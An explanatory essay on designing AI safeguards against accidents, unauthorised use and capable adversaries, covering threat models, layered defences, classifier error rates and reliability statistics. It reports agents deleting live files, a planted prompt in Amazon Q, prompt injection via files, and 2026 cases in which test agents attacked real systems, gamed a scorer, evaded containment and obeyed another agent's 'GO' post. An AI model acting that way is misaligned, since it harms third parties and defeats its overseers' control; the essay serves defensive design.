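# Designing AI Safeguards for Accidents and for Capable Adversaries

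## Accidents, unauthorised use and deliberate attack

AI safeguards are the measures a developer or operator uses to prevent, limit or detect harmful behaviour by a deployed AI system and harmful use of it. They include training that makes a chatbot decline to help with a weapon, checks on who may open an account, and limits on which files an AI program may change. Engineers in older fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long treated protection against accidents separately from protection against attacks, because a measure that works well against one can be nearly useless against the other. Safeguard designers therefore start with a threat model, which is a description of who or what could cause harm and the means and access they would have.

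Suppose a company gives its engineers a coding agent, an AI system that can read, write and delete files and run commands on a user's behalf, and a folder of live customer records disappears. An engineer may have asked the agent to clear out a test folder, and the agent mistook the live folder for a copy. An employee who wasn't authorised to use the records may have found that the agent could reach them and told it to delete them. Or an outsider may have hidden an instruction in a document that the agent read during another job, and the agent followed it. The damage is the same in each case, but a fix for one would do little about the others.

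Mistakes of this kind do happen. In September 2026 a developer told a coding agent to work only on copies of his files, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The test environment held 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case his live working files. The agent followed the junctions while cleaning up and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them live. The only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details may be unreliable. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* covers a similar loss in April 2026, also based on the victim's account. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, said that an agent wiped the company's production database and its backups with one call to the company's cloud provider.

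Public cases of employees overstepping their permissions with an agent are harder to find. The closest is a disputed incident at Amazon. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records a reported 13-hour interruption of a cost-tracking service in mainland China in December 2025. Engineers had allegedly let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Amazon rejects that account and blames "misconfigured access controls". According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Nobody has claimed that the engineer meant to exceed his authority, so the case is closer to an accident than to unauthorised use. It still shows how an agent inherits whatever access its user has.

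The planted instruction has a clearer precedent. Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) disclosed that in July 2025 someone used an access token with overly broad permissions to insert malicious code into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and that customers received the code in version 1.84.0. The inserted prompt told the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources as part of a "cleaning" task, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The prompt never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error.

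### Three kinds of threat

An accident is unintended harm caused by error, malfunction, misconfiguration or misunderstanding. Unauthorised use is use by someone who has no right to the system or exceeds their rights, and who puts little effort or skill into defeating safeguards. A capable adversary is a person or group with the skill, resources and patience to search for a way through safeguards and adapt to them.

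| | Intent | Skill | Resources | What happens after a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody wants the harm | None involved | None involved | The same fault recurs whenever the same conditions do |
| Unauthorised use | The user means to overstep, though perhaps not to do damage | That of an ordinary user | A login and a little time | The user mostly gives up, or tries something obvious |
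| Capable adversary | The attacker wants what the safeguard exists to prevent | Knows how such safeguards work and fail | Time, money, tools, perhaps many accounts | The attacker studies the block and changes method |

The lines between accidents, unauthorised use and deliberate attack are not sharp. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point to casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Such users intend mischief but would not put sustained effort into it.

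*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts threats differently, by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, in misalignment it is the AI system, and in mistakes it is nobody. A fourth group, structural risks, covers harms that arise when many parties interact and no single one is at fault. The misuse category includes both the nosy employee and the professional hacking team, which is reasonable for identifying where harm comes from but less helpful for deciding how strong a safeguard needs to be. Agents can also cross barriers without a malicious user, and those cases fit awkwardly into any of these schemes. A safeguard's design basis, meaning how severe an accident or how strong an opponent it should withstand, is a separate decision.

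### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from their paper's scope on the grounds that standard safety engineering, especially testing, can drastically reduce them when there is no adversary. Testing is effective because each use of a system is like a random draw from the situations that arise in practice, and harm follows when the system handles that situation badly. If that happens once in a million uses, a service with a million uses a day can expect about one such accident a day, and halving the rate halves the harm. Engineers can predict the number of accidents fairly well from good records of past use, except for those caused by rare events that the records don't contain.

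An adversary looks for a bad situation and, having found one, brings it about as often as he likes. Qi and colleagues write that a route to failure that accident might trigger once in a million times "might be 100% exploited by an attacker controlling the route". A designer who fears accidents tries to minimise the average loss over the situations that users actually produce, while one who fears an adversary tries to minimise the largest loss over all the situations that the adversary could produce. Removing half of the bad situations halves the average loss if they were equally likely and equally harmful, but it may leave the largest loss unchanged. It does lengthen the adversary's search, so skill, resources and patience belong in the definition of a capable adversary because they determine how long he can keep searching.

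The classic statement of the contrast between accidents and attacks comes from computer security. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham compared the everyday job of programming "Murphy's" computer, where whatever can go wrong will, with that of programming the devil's. They were writing about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines prove who they are. They wrote that a network under an opponent's control may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

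One of their cases is a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while the mainframe was busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it offline. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number beside it. A thief who noticed this used a card-encoding machine to change the account number on his own card to somebody else's, then withdrew the victim's money with his own PIN. Years of ordinary wear would not have exposed the flaw, because a scratched or fading card would almost never end up with another customer's valid number on it. The thief then taught the trick to others, who needed much less skill than he did, so an operator who expects only unskilled misuse can still face a method that a skilled person devised.

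Expert scrutiny was not enough either. The protocols that Anderson and Needham studied are only two to five messages long, yet serious flaws went unnoticed in one for twelve years and in another for seventeen. Needham had helped design the second in 1978. To exploit its flaw, an attacker relays messages between two parties until one of them is convinced that he is talking to the other. A weak player can use the same trick in postal chess, taking on two grandmasters at once and passing each one's moves to the other. The protocol runs correctly when nobody interferes, so normal operation would not have exposed the problem.

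Most attackers are less clever than this may suggest. Anderson and Needham also cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. One prepayment electricity meter protected the value encoded in a customer's token but not the tariff, so a token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per unit would run the meter almost forever. Much of practical security work consists of removing openings like that one, which a designer can do without assuming that attackers are brilliant.

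### The checksum and the key

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) quantifies the difference with an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula, so that Bob can detect damage. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives and compares the result with the checksum he received.

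A 32-bit checksum has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If noise scrambles a message thoroughly, the checksum of the scrambled version is effectively a random one of those values, so it matches the original checksum by chance in about one in 4.3 billion corrupted messages, which is rare enough to ignore for most purposes.

If Eve controls the line, she can change "pay 100" to "pay 10,000", run the public formula on her version and attach the result. Bob's comparison will then succeed every time. A longer checksum would not stop her. At 64 bits, random corruption gets through about once in 18 billion billion cases, but Eve's altered message still always gets through.

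A message authentication code stops Eve. Alice computes it from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can alter the message, but without the key she cannot compute the code for her version and has to guess. With a 32-bit code, each guess would have one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. A designer would want a longer code because Eve, unlike noise, can deliberately keep trying. The same code also detects accidental damage, but Alice and Bob must now protect the key.

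Even this covers only part of what Eve might do. She can record a genuine message and resend it with its code a week later. Several of the failures that Anderson and Needham describe depend on this kind of timing. In one protocol, an attacker could keep an old session key valid indefinitely by repeatedly returning it to the trusted server, which gave it a new timestamp each time.

The comparison with AI systems is loose but useful. Like the keyed code, a login depends on a secret. A model's training to refuse help with a crime depends instead on the model classifying each request correctly, and anyone with an account can reword a refused request and try again.

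### Safety and security

Lin and colleagues build their definitions on this example. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. By these definitions, a self-driving car can be safe in traffic but insecure because a hacker can take it over remotely. For Qi and colleagues, safety instead concerns the harm a system does to the world around it, and security concerns protecting the system itself from malicious people. They add that safety researchers have mostly assumed no adversary, while security researchers nearly always assume one.

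The two definitions differ in how they classify a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Under the definition based on intent, a jailbreak is entirely a security matter. Qi and colleagues would call the breach a security failure and count any resulting harm in the outside world under safety. The distinction bears on a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Some critics dismiss them because the bomb-making advice they extract is naive and impractical. Security researchers reply that the broken guardrail is itself a failure, and that developers should learn to defend guardrails before models can provide dangerous information. The critics' objection had some merit for weak models, but it has less as models become more capable.

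Both papers criticise the inconsistent use of "safety" and "security" elsewhere. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. Some researchers class security problems under safety, others treat safety as part of security, and a US government funding programme for "safe" learning systems excluded work on adversaries. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with the security of AI.

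A researcher may call for "AI safety" rules with attackers in mind, and an official who uses the word more narrowly may then write rules that leave attackers out. Something similar happened with medical devices. US regulators already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but cybersecurity did not clearly count as one until the Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance in 2014. Congress legislated on it in 2022. Rules that name the threats they cover, such as accidents, unauthorised use or capable adversaries, do not depend on how readers interpret "safety".

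Confusing accidents with attacks also leads people to misjudge whether a safeguard works. Researchers who break a model's refusals sometimes conclude that the refusals are worthless. Qi and colleagues answer that refusal training does reduce accidental harm, and that evaluators should score it separately for accidents and for attacks.

### What a request meets on its way

The usual safeguards are applied in a rough order, and a single request to the company's coding agent will go through most of them. Engineers call this arrangement layered safeguards, or defence in depth, when harm can occur only if every layer fails.

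Account checks come first, with the operator deciding who may log in and what each role may do. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers can restrict models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved purposes, and can tighten the limits on a user who keeps setting off alarms. These checks work best against unauthorised use. They don't stop an authorised engineer from making an honest mistake, and they also fail against the nosy employee if his role has more access than it needs.

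Next the request may reach an input classifier, a separate model that reads it and flags or blocks it if it looks dangerous. Many classifiers produce a probability of harm, and the operator sets the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. When a safeguard blocks a harmless request or action, the error is a false positive, and when it lets a dangerous one through, the error is a false negative. With the model and method fixed, an operator can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

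The request then reaches the main model, which has had refusal training. This is further training, done after the model has learned its general abilities, that teaches it to decline harmful requests. Developers typically collect many prohibited requests and adjust the model until it rarely complies with them. Qi and colleagues observe that this reduces risk on a fixed set of examples, which is the method suited to accidents. People who write jailbreaks look for wordings outside that set.

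If the model decides to act, tool permissions determine which actions it may take. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a mode that sorts the coding agent's actions into three tiers. The agent may search and read files freely. It may also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes through version control. Other actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project, need approval from a classifier.

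The older arrangement relied on users instead of a classifier to stop dangerous commands, and they often failed to do so. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real engineers because they were not working on their own code. However, neither limitation easily explains why testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

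Tools also bring in new text, which creates a risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. The planted prompt in Amazon Q does not quite fit this definition because it arrived inside the product, though the press called it prompt injection. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes a clearer example. If the user had the agent open a malicious file with a common search command, text in the file could lead the agent to run commands without asking, and in some cases invisible characters disguised them. Anthropic scans tool results for such text and, when something looks suspicious, adds a warning before the agent reads it.

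An output classifier examines what the model produces before it takes effect. In a chatbot it checks the answer. In a coding agent it also checks the proposed action, and this is the job of the classifier from the third tier of permissions. Anthropic gives that classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict. A quick filter that leans towards blocking runs first, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, most of them presumably routine, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. However, the second stage also raised the false negative rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The 17% represents only about nine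 misses, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The last safeguards are monitoring and response. Operators keep logs, look for patterns across many requests, and then suspend accounts, revoke credentials or repair the system. After the Amazon Q incident, AWS replaced the token, removed the malicious code and released a new version. Claude Code involves a person again after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Monitoring often comes too late for a fast accident (in one case, 48,000 files were lost in a hundred seconds), but it is better suited to catching an adversary who has to search for a weakness, because failed attempts leave traces.

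Developers test these safeguards by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat them. A real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers, so Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser blocking thresholds. They also recommend keeping testers separate from the people who built the defences. To test its classifier, Anthropic hired the research organisation Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks it had held back. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not describe ordinary traffic, where most danger comes from mistakes. It is also not an attacker's chance of success, since someone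 who finds an attack that works can keep using it until the operator notices.

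## Failures that are neither plain accident nor plain attack

Threats are easy to sort into accidents, unauthorised use and capable adversaries when one party causes the harm and its intentions are clear. AI agents often complicate this because the person giving the orders, the system carrying them out and the person who gains from the result can be three different parties.

### Honest users and trusted insiders

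When an engineer's agent obeys an instruction planted by an attacker, the engineer meant no harm, and the loss looks to him like a malfunction. The operator must still design for the attacker, who never logs in, and a defence against prompt injection has to withstand the attacker's later attempts as well as the first.

An agent can also take orders from a source with no authority even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when the company was testing many agents at once. One agent noted in its written reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and went ahead. A human attacker who could write to that board might have achieved the same thing.

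An insider with valid access may be a nosy employee who gives up at the first refusal, or a capable adversary who is already past most of the barriers, knows which actions the company logs and can wait months for a gap. Either may also run the wrong command by mistake.

The operator can't tell from the login which of these it is dealing with, so measures that work without knowing are valuable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This limits the damage a careless or hostile employee can do. Anthropic is also building controls to stop its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

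### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two incidents that became public in July 2026 are harder to classify. In both, AI agents under test got past protections on real systems that nobody had intended them to touch.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were taking capture-the-flag tests, which require a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open without either company knowing. While looking for the hidden text, the models ended up attacking real systems.

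Anthropic had started its review a week earlier, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a model had broken into an outside organisation, four of them involving the same company. In the most serious case, the models got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model released code that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before the disclosure had noticed nothing. Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported finding nothing else as severe.

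Anthropic changed its mind about what kind of failure the incidents were. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, and alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers want. Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed, and that it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. By 31 August it was describing a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

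The September revision drew on experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the run that had affected the 15 systems and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which was responsible for the database incident, had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

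A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, had stopped on its own after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. In July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, which made the earlier stop look more like luck. Anthropic now names two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when that could cause harm.

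The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead calls the affair "a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures". That problem was necessary for the incidents, and Anthropic agrees that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four. But the choice of model also matters. In a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behaviour on real systems. If the gap is even roughly right, the likelihood of harm depended in large part on the model once the open connection had made harm possible.

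### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI, by contrast, had built and tested a barrier meant to keep its agents off the internet and isolated from one another. In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can develop working attacks on software, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. From 8 July agents were reaching the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

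METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, took no payment, but its report isn't fully independent. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR acknowledges that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

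Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents found a shortcut to the answers within hours, but they reasoned that the automatic scorer would reject any answer obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The check they were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

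Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them.

There were ordinary human lapses too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

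OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of trying to solve the test. The company also describes the actions as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot". Yet the report compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors, and OpenAI advises other organisations to prepare for attackers who deliberately use such groups of agents.

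Hugging Face changed its view in a similar way. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it and said it had reported it to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. One of his employees told reporters that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

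The software developer and blogger Simon Willison files the incident under "accidental-cyberattacks" on his site, and he is right that no person wanted it (Willison, 2026). But the label leaves out METR's finding, from the transcripts, that agents joined the attack despite recognising in their reasoning that it was out of scope. Some other agents refused to take part.

### Intent and adaptive search

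The events most useful to a safeguard designer happened just before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised an internal service. It revoked their access, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and to get online. OpenAI's agents worked around the restrictions, as a capable adversary would. By contrast, the coding agent that followed folder links into a developer's live files would presumably have left those files alone once somebody removed the links.

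Intent and adaptive search are therefore separate matters. Intent determines blame, which is why Hugging Face went to law enforcement and why its chief executive later softened his tone. How strong a barrier needs to be depends on whether the source of the failure searches for a way through and changes method when blocked. If it does, engineers have to allow for how long the search can go on. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared what they found. Barriers around tests like these need to be about as strong as barriers against a capable adversary, even if every person involved means well.

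The adaptation can also happen across runs. OpenAI reports that the agents of 8 July came from a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier message board and unintended internet access. Training can thus preserve a habit of looking for ways out after the original agents' runs have ended. Anthropic seems to have had a related problem in mind when it built a monitor for its training environments, because it changed the design to avoid giving models an incentive to evade the monitor.

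Agents under test differ from criminals in that their developer can remove much of their motive. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It would still be unwise to weaken the barrier because of this change, since OpenAI had not anticipated the motive behind the July attack.

### Should engineers care about the cause?

There is a respectable case that all this sorting by cause is a distraction. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed moving security analysis away from threats and towards the system structure that lets a threat do damage. William Young and Nancy Leveson, systems engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the argument more fully the following year. It runs roughly like this:

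1. Safety and security engineers both exist to prevent losses. A release of radioactivity is the same loss whether a design error or a saboteur caused it, and investigators may never establish what anybody intended.
2. A threat produces a loss only when the system is in a state that allows it.
3. Systems can enter such states without any part failing. Whoever or whatever controls a process relies on a picture of that process, and harm follows when the picture is wrong. A crew that fires on a friendly aircraft may have lost a signal or received a false one, and the unsafe action is the same.
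4. Engineers control the design of their own system but know little about everyone who might attack it. The list of losses they cannot accept is short, while the list of possible threats is very long.
5. They should therefore begin with the unacceptable losses, work out which actions could lead to them, and constrain those actions whatever the cause. Attackers come in at the end, as one more way for a constraint to fail.

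The argument fits Anthropic's incidents well. The staff misunderstood the network, and the prompts passed their mistake on to the models. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. Leveson (2020) went further in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* and proposed a single definition to cover both fields.

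Engineers can use this argument to decide which states to rule out, but not how firmly to rule them out. An opponent who adapts affects how firmly in at least three ways. The first is by making unlikely failures more likely. The route out of OpenAI's test depended on a combination of several previously unknown flaws. Ordinary use would almost never have produced that combination, but agents that were searching put it together within days.

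OpenAI had tested and validated its barrier before the incident, but a passed test shows only that the testers did not get through with the methods and time they had. The result also becomes outdated as small changes to the system open new gaps. OpenAI now recommends that organisations keep attacking their own defences with AI agents.

Publishing the design of a flood barrier doesn't make a flood any worse, and it lets other engineers find mistakes. OpenAI's agents, however, used the public paper and code for ExploitGym to plan their cheating. They were misled partly because the company's internal scorer differed from the published one. Secrecy can mislead an opponent in this way, but here it led the agents to keep attacking for no gain.

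Young and Leveson can fairly reply that their method does consider attackers, and that starting with them leads engineers to overlook simple errors that even unskilled people can exploit. However, they had only early case studies to support the security version when they proposed it, and considering attackers last does not determine how much effort the constraint must withstand. "No test may reach an outside system" is a sensible constraint for both companies. Checking the network settings before each run would probably have enforced it in Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI's agents got through a barrier that its engineers had already checked.

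## How large a safeguard must be

Whether OpenAI's barrier was strong enough depends on its design basis, the worst event or opponent its engineers meant it to withstand. Designers accept the risk of anything worse or leave it to other measures. A town that builds its sea wall for a once-in-200-years flood expects a higher one eventually and plans warnings and evacuations for it.

A design basis for accidents is normally a tolerable failure rate, while for an adversary it is the amount of effort the safeguard should withstand. The two are hard to convert into each other, so a developer who faces both threats has to calculate them separately.

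### Counting accidents

For accidents, the calculation is a product of three numbers:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × consequence

Exposure is the number of occasions on which something could go wrong, the failure rate is the share of those occasions on which it does, and the consequence is the average damage per failure. Suppose a coding agent takes 10 million actions a day across all its users, and one action in 10 million is a serious error such as deleting live data. The operator should then expect an average of one serious error a day, or 365 a year. If the errors are independent, about 37% of days will have none and about 26% will have two or more.

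If the operator will tolerate one such error a year, a safeguard on the agent must stop 364 out of every 365, a miss rate of at most about 0.27%. Anthropic's two-stage classifier, with its 17% miss rate, would only reduce losses from one a day to roughly one every six days. Its 0.4% false positive rate would mean 40,000 interruptions a day at this volume.

The operator can also work on the other two factors. If backups turn nine in ten losses into brief inconveniences, they reduce the expected harm about as much as cutting the error rate tenfold.

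Ordinary expectations can require a very low failure rate, as civil aviation shows. Regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million flying hours. They thought the requirement reasonable because the system is only one of many on the aircraft that could fail. The coding agent passes 100 million actions in ten days, so an error rate that sounds negligible per action can still be far too high.

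One weakness of expected harm as a guide is that it treats very different risks as equal. A loss of $1,000 every day and a loss of $365 million once in a thousand years both average $365,000 a year, but a company that can absorb the first might not survive the second. Designers therefore often consider the worst consequence separately from the average. Car makers, for example, grade a possible fault by how badly it could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could regain control. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), only a fault with the worst grade on all three gets the strictest safety level.

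### What a clean test record proves

The formula requires a failure rate, and the obvious way to estimate one for a new system is to test it. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

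The rule requires more testing than people tend to expect. If the coding agent completes 300,000 test actions without a serious error, its serious error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000, or 100 serious errors a day at full volume. The operator would need 30 million clean actions to support a rate of 1 in 10 million, and about 11 billion to support a rate of one serious error a year. The agent's entire traffic would take three years to reach 11 billion actions.

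The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini write that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the program will meet, and that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another. An agent that wipes live files by following Windows junctions could pass any number of tests in folders that don't contain junctions. Running the same thousand tasks 10,000 times also doesn't count as 10 million independent trials, because the tester learns nothing new from most of the runs. After changing the model, the developer has to restart the count of trials, at least in part, because a fix can introduce a new fault.

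Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Similarly, a tester who only checks whether an AI agent finished its task will record a success even if the agent wiped a folder along the way.

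Even perfect tests can't establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it lasts another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer has even odds of seeing another 1,000, so even odds of a billion more would take a billion hours of observation. An observer with good reasons to trust the program beforehand can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini found that anyone claiming a median of a million hours after testing for a thousand essentially has to believe that figure from the start.

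In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure would still give engineers a poor estimate of the rate.

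Fixing faults as they appear makes a program more reliable, but the improvement slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

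AI developers can, however, run many copies of a model at once and so collect trials much faster than users generate them. Butler and Finelli similarly calculated that engineers could check a system that acts only once a day to the same standard in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they pointed out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test set-up and the method of deciding what counts as a failure can be trusted. An automated judge that can't detect a certain kind of damage will report no failures of that kind, however many trials it scores.

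Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the fixed limit that other authors have cited them for, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They also disagree with engineers who want better development practices instead of probabilities, which those engineers think have no place in judging design faults and only encourage self-deception. Anyone who prefers one practice to another is claiming that it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probabilities. When the evidence cannot show that a system meets the required rate, Littlewood and Strigini would have decision-makers either keep the system out of use or openly accept a less demanding requirement. Either choice seems better than keeping a demanding rate that nobody can check.

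### Counting an attacker's attempts

An attacker can make as many attempts as his money and patience allow, so the designer has to compare the effort needed to break through the safeguard with the attacker's resources and potential gain.

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent probability p = 1/10,000 of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that Butler and Finelli use for accidental software failures. That chance is 63% for 10,000 attempts and 95% for 30,000, which is the rule of three applied to an attacker's attempts. A safeguard that stops 99.99% of attempts will therefore probably fail against someone willing to make 10,000.

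The average cost of breaking through a safeguard is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs ten cents and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the average is $1,000. An attacker with $10,000 could make 100,000 attempts, so the designer would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 1 in 2 million to keep the attacker's overall chance of success at 5%. Making attempts more expensive also lowers the overall chance. If the attacker lost an account with every failure and had to pay $10 to replace it, $10,000 would buy only about 1,000 attempts, and a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per attempt would be low enough.

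Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures illustrate the scale of the problem but don't predict what a particular attacker will achieve. An attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed, but if a safeguard blocks a whole family of similar attempts, repeating them gains nothing. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that keep looking for a way past a barrier, except that the number of attempts depends on how many agents there are and how long they run, rather than on a budget. OpenAI's agents also shared what they found, which made their attempts even less independent.

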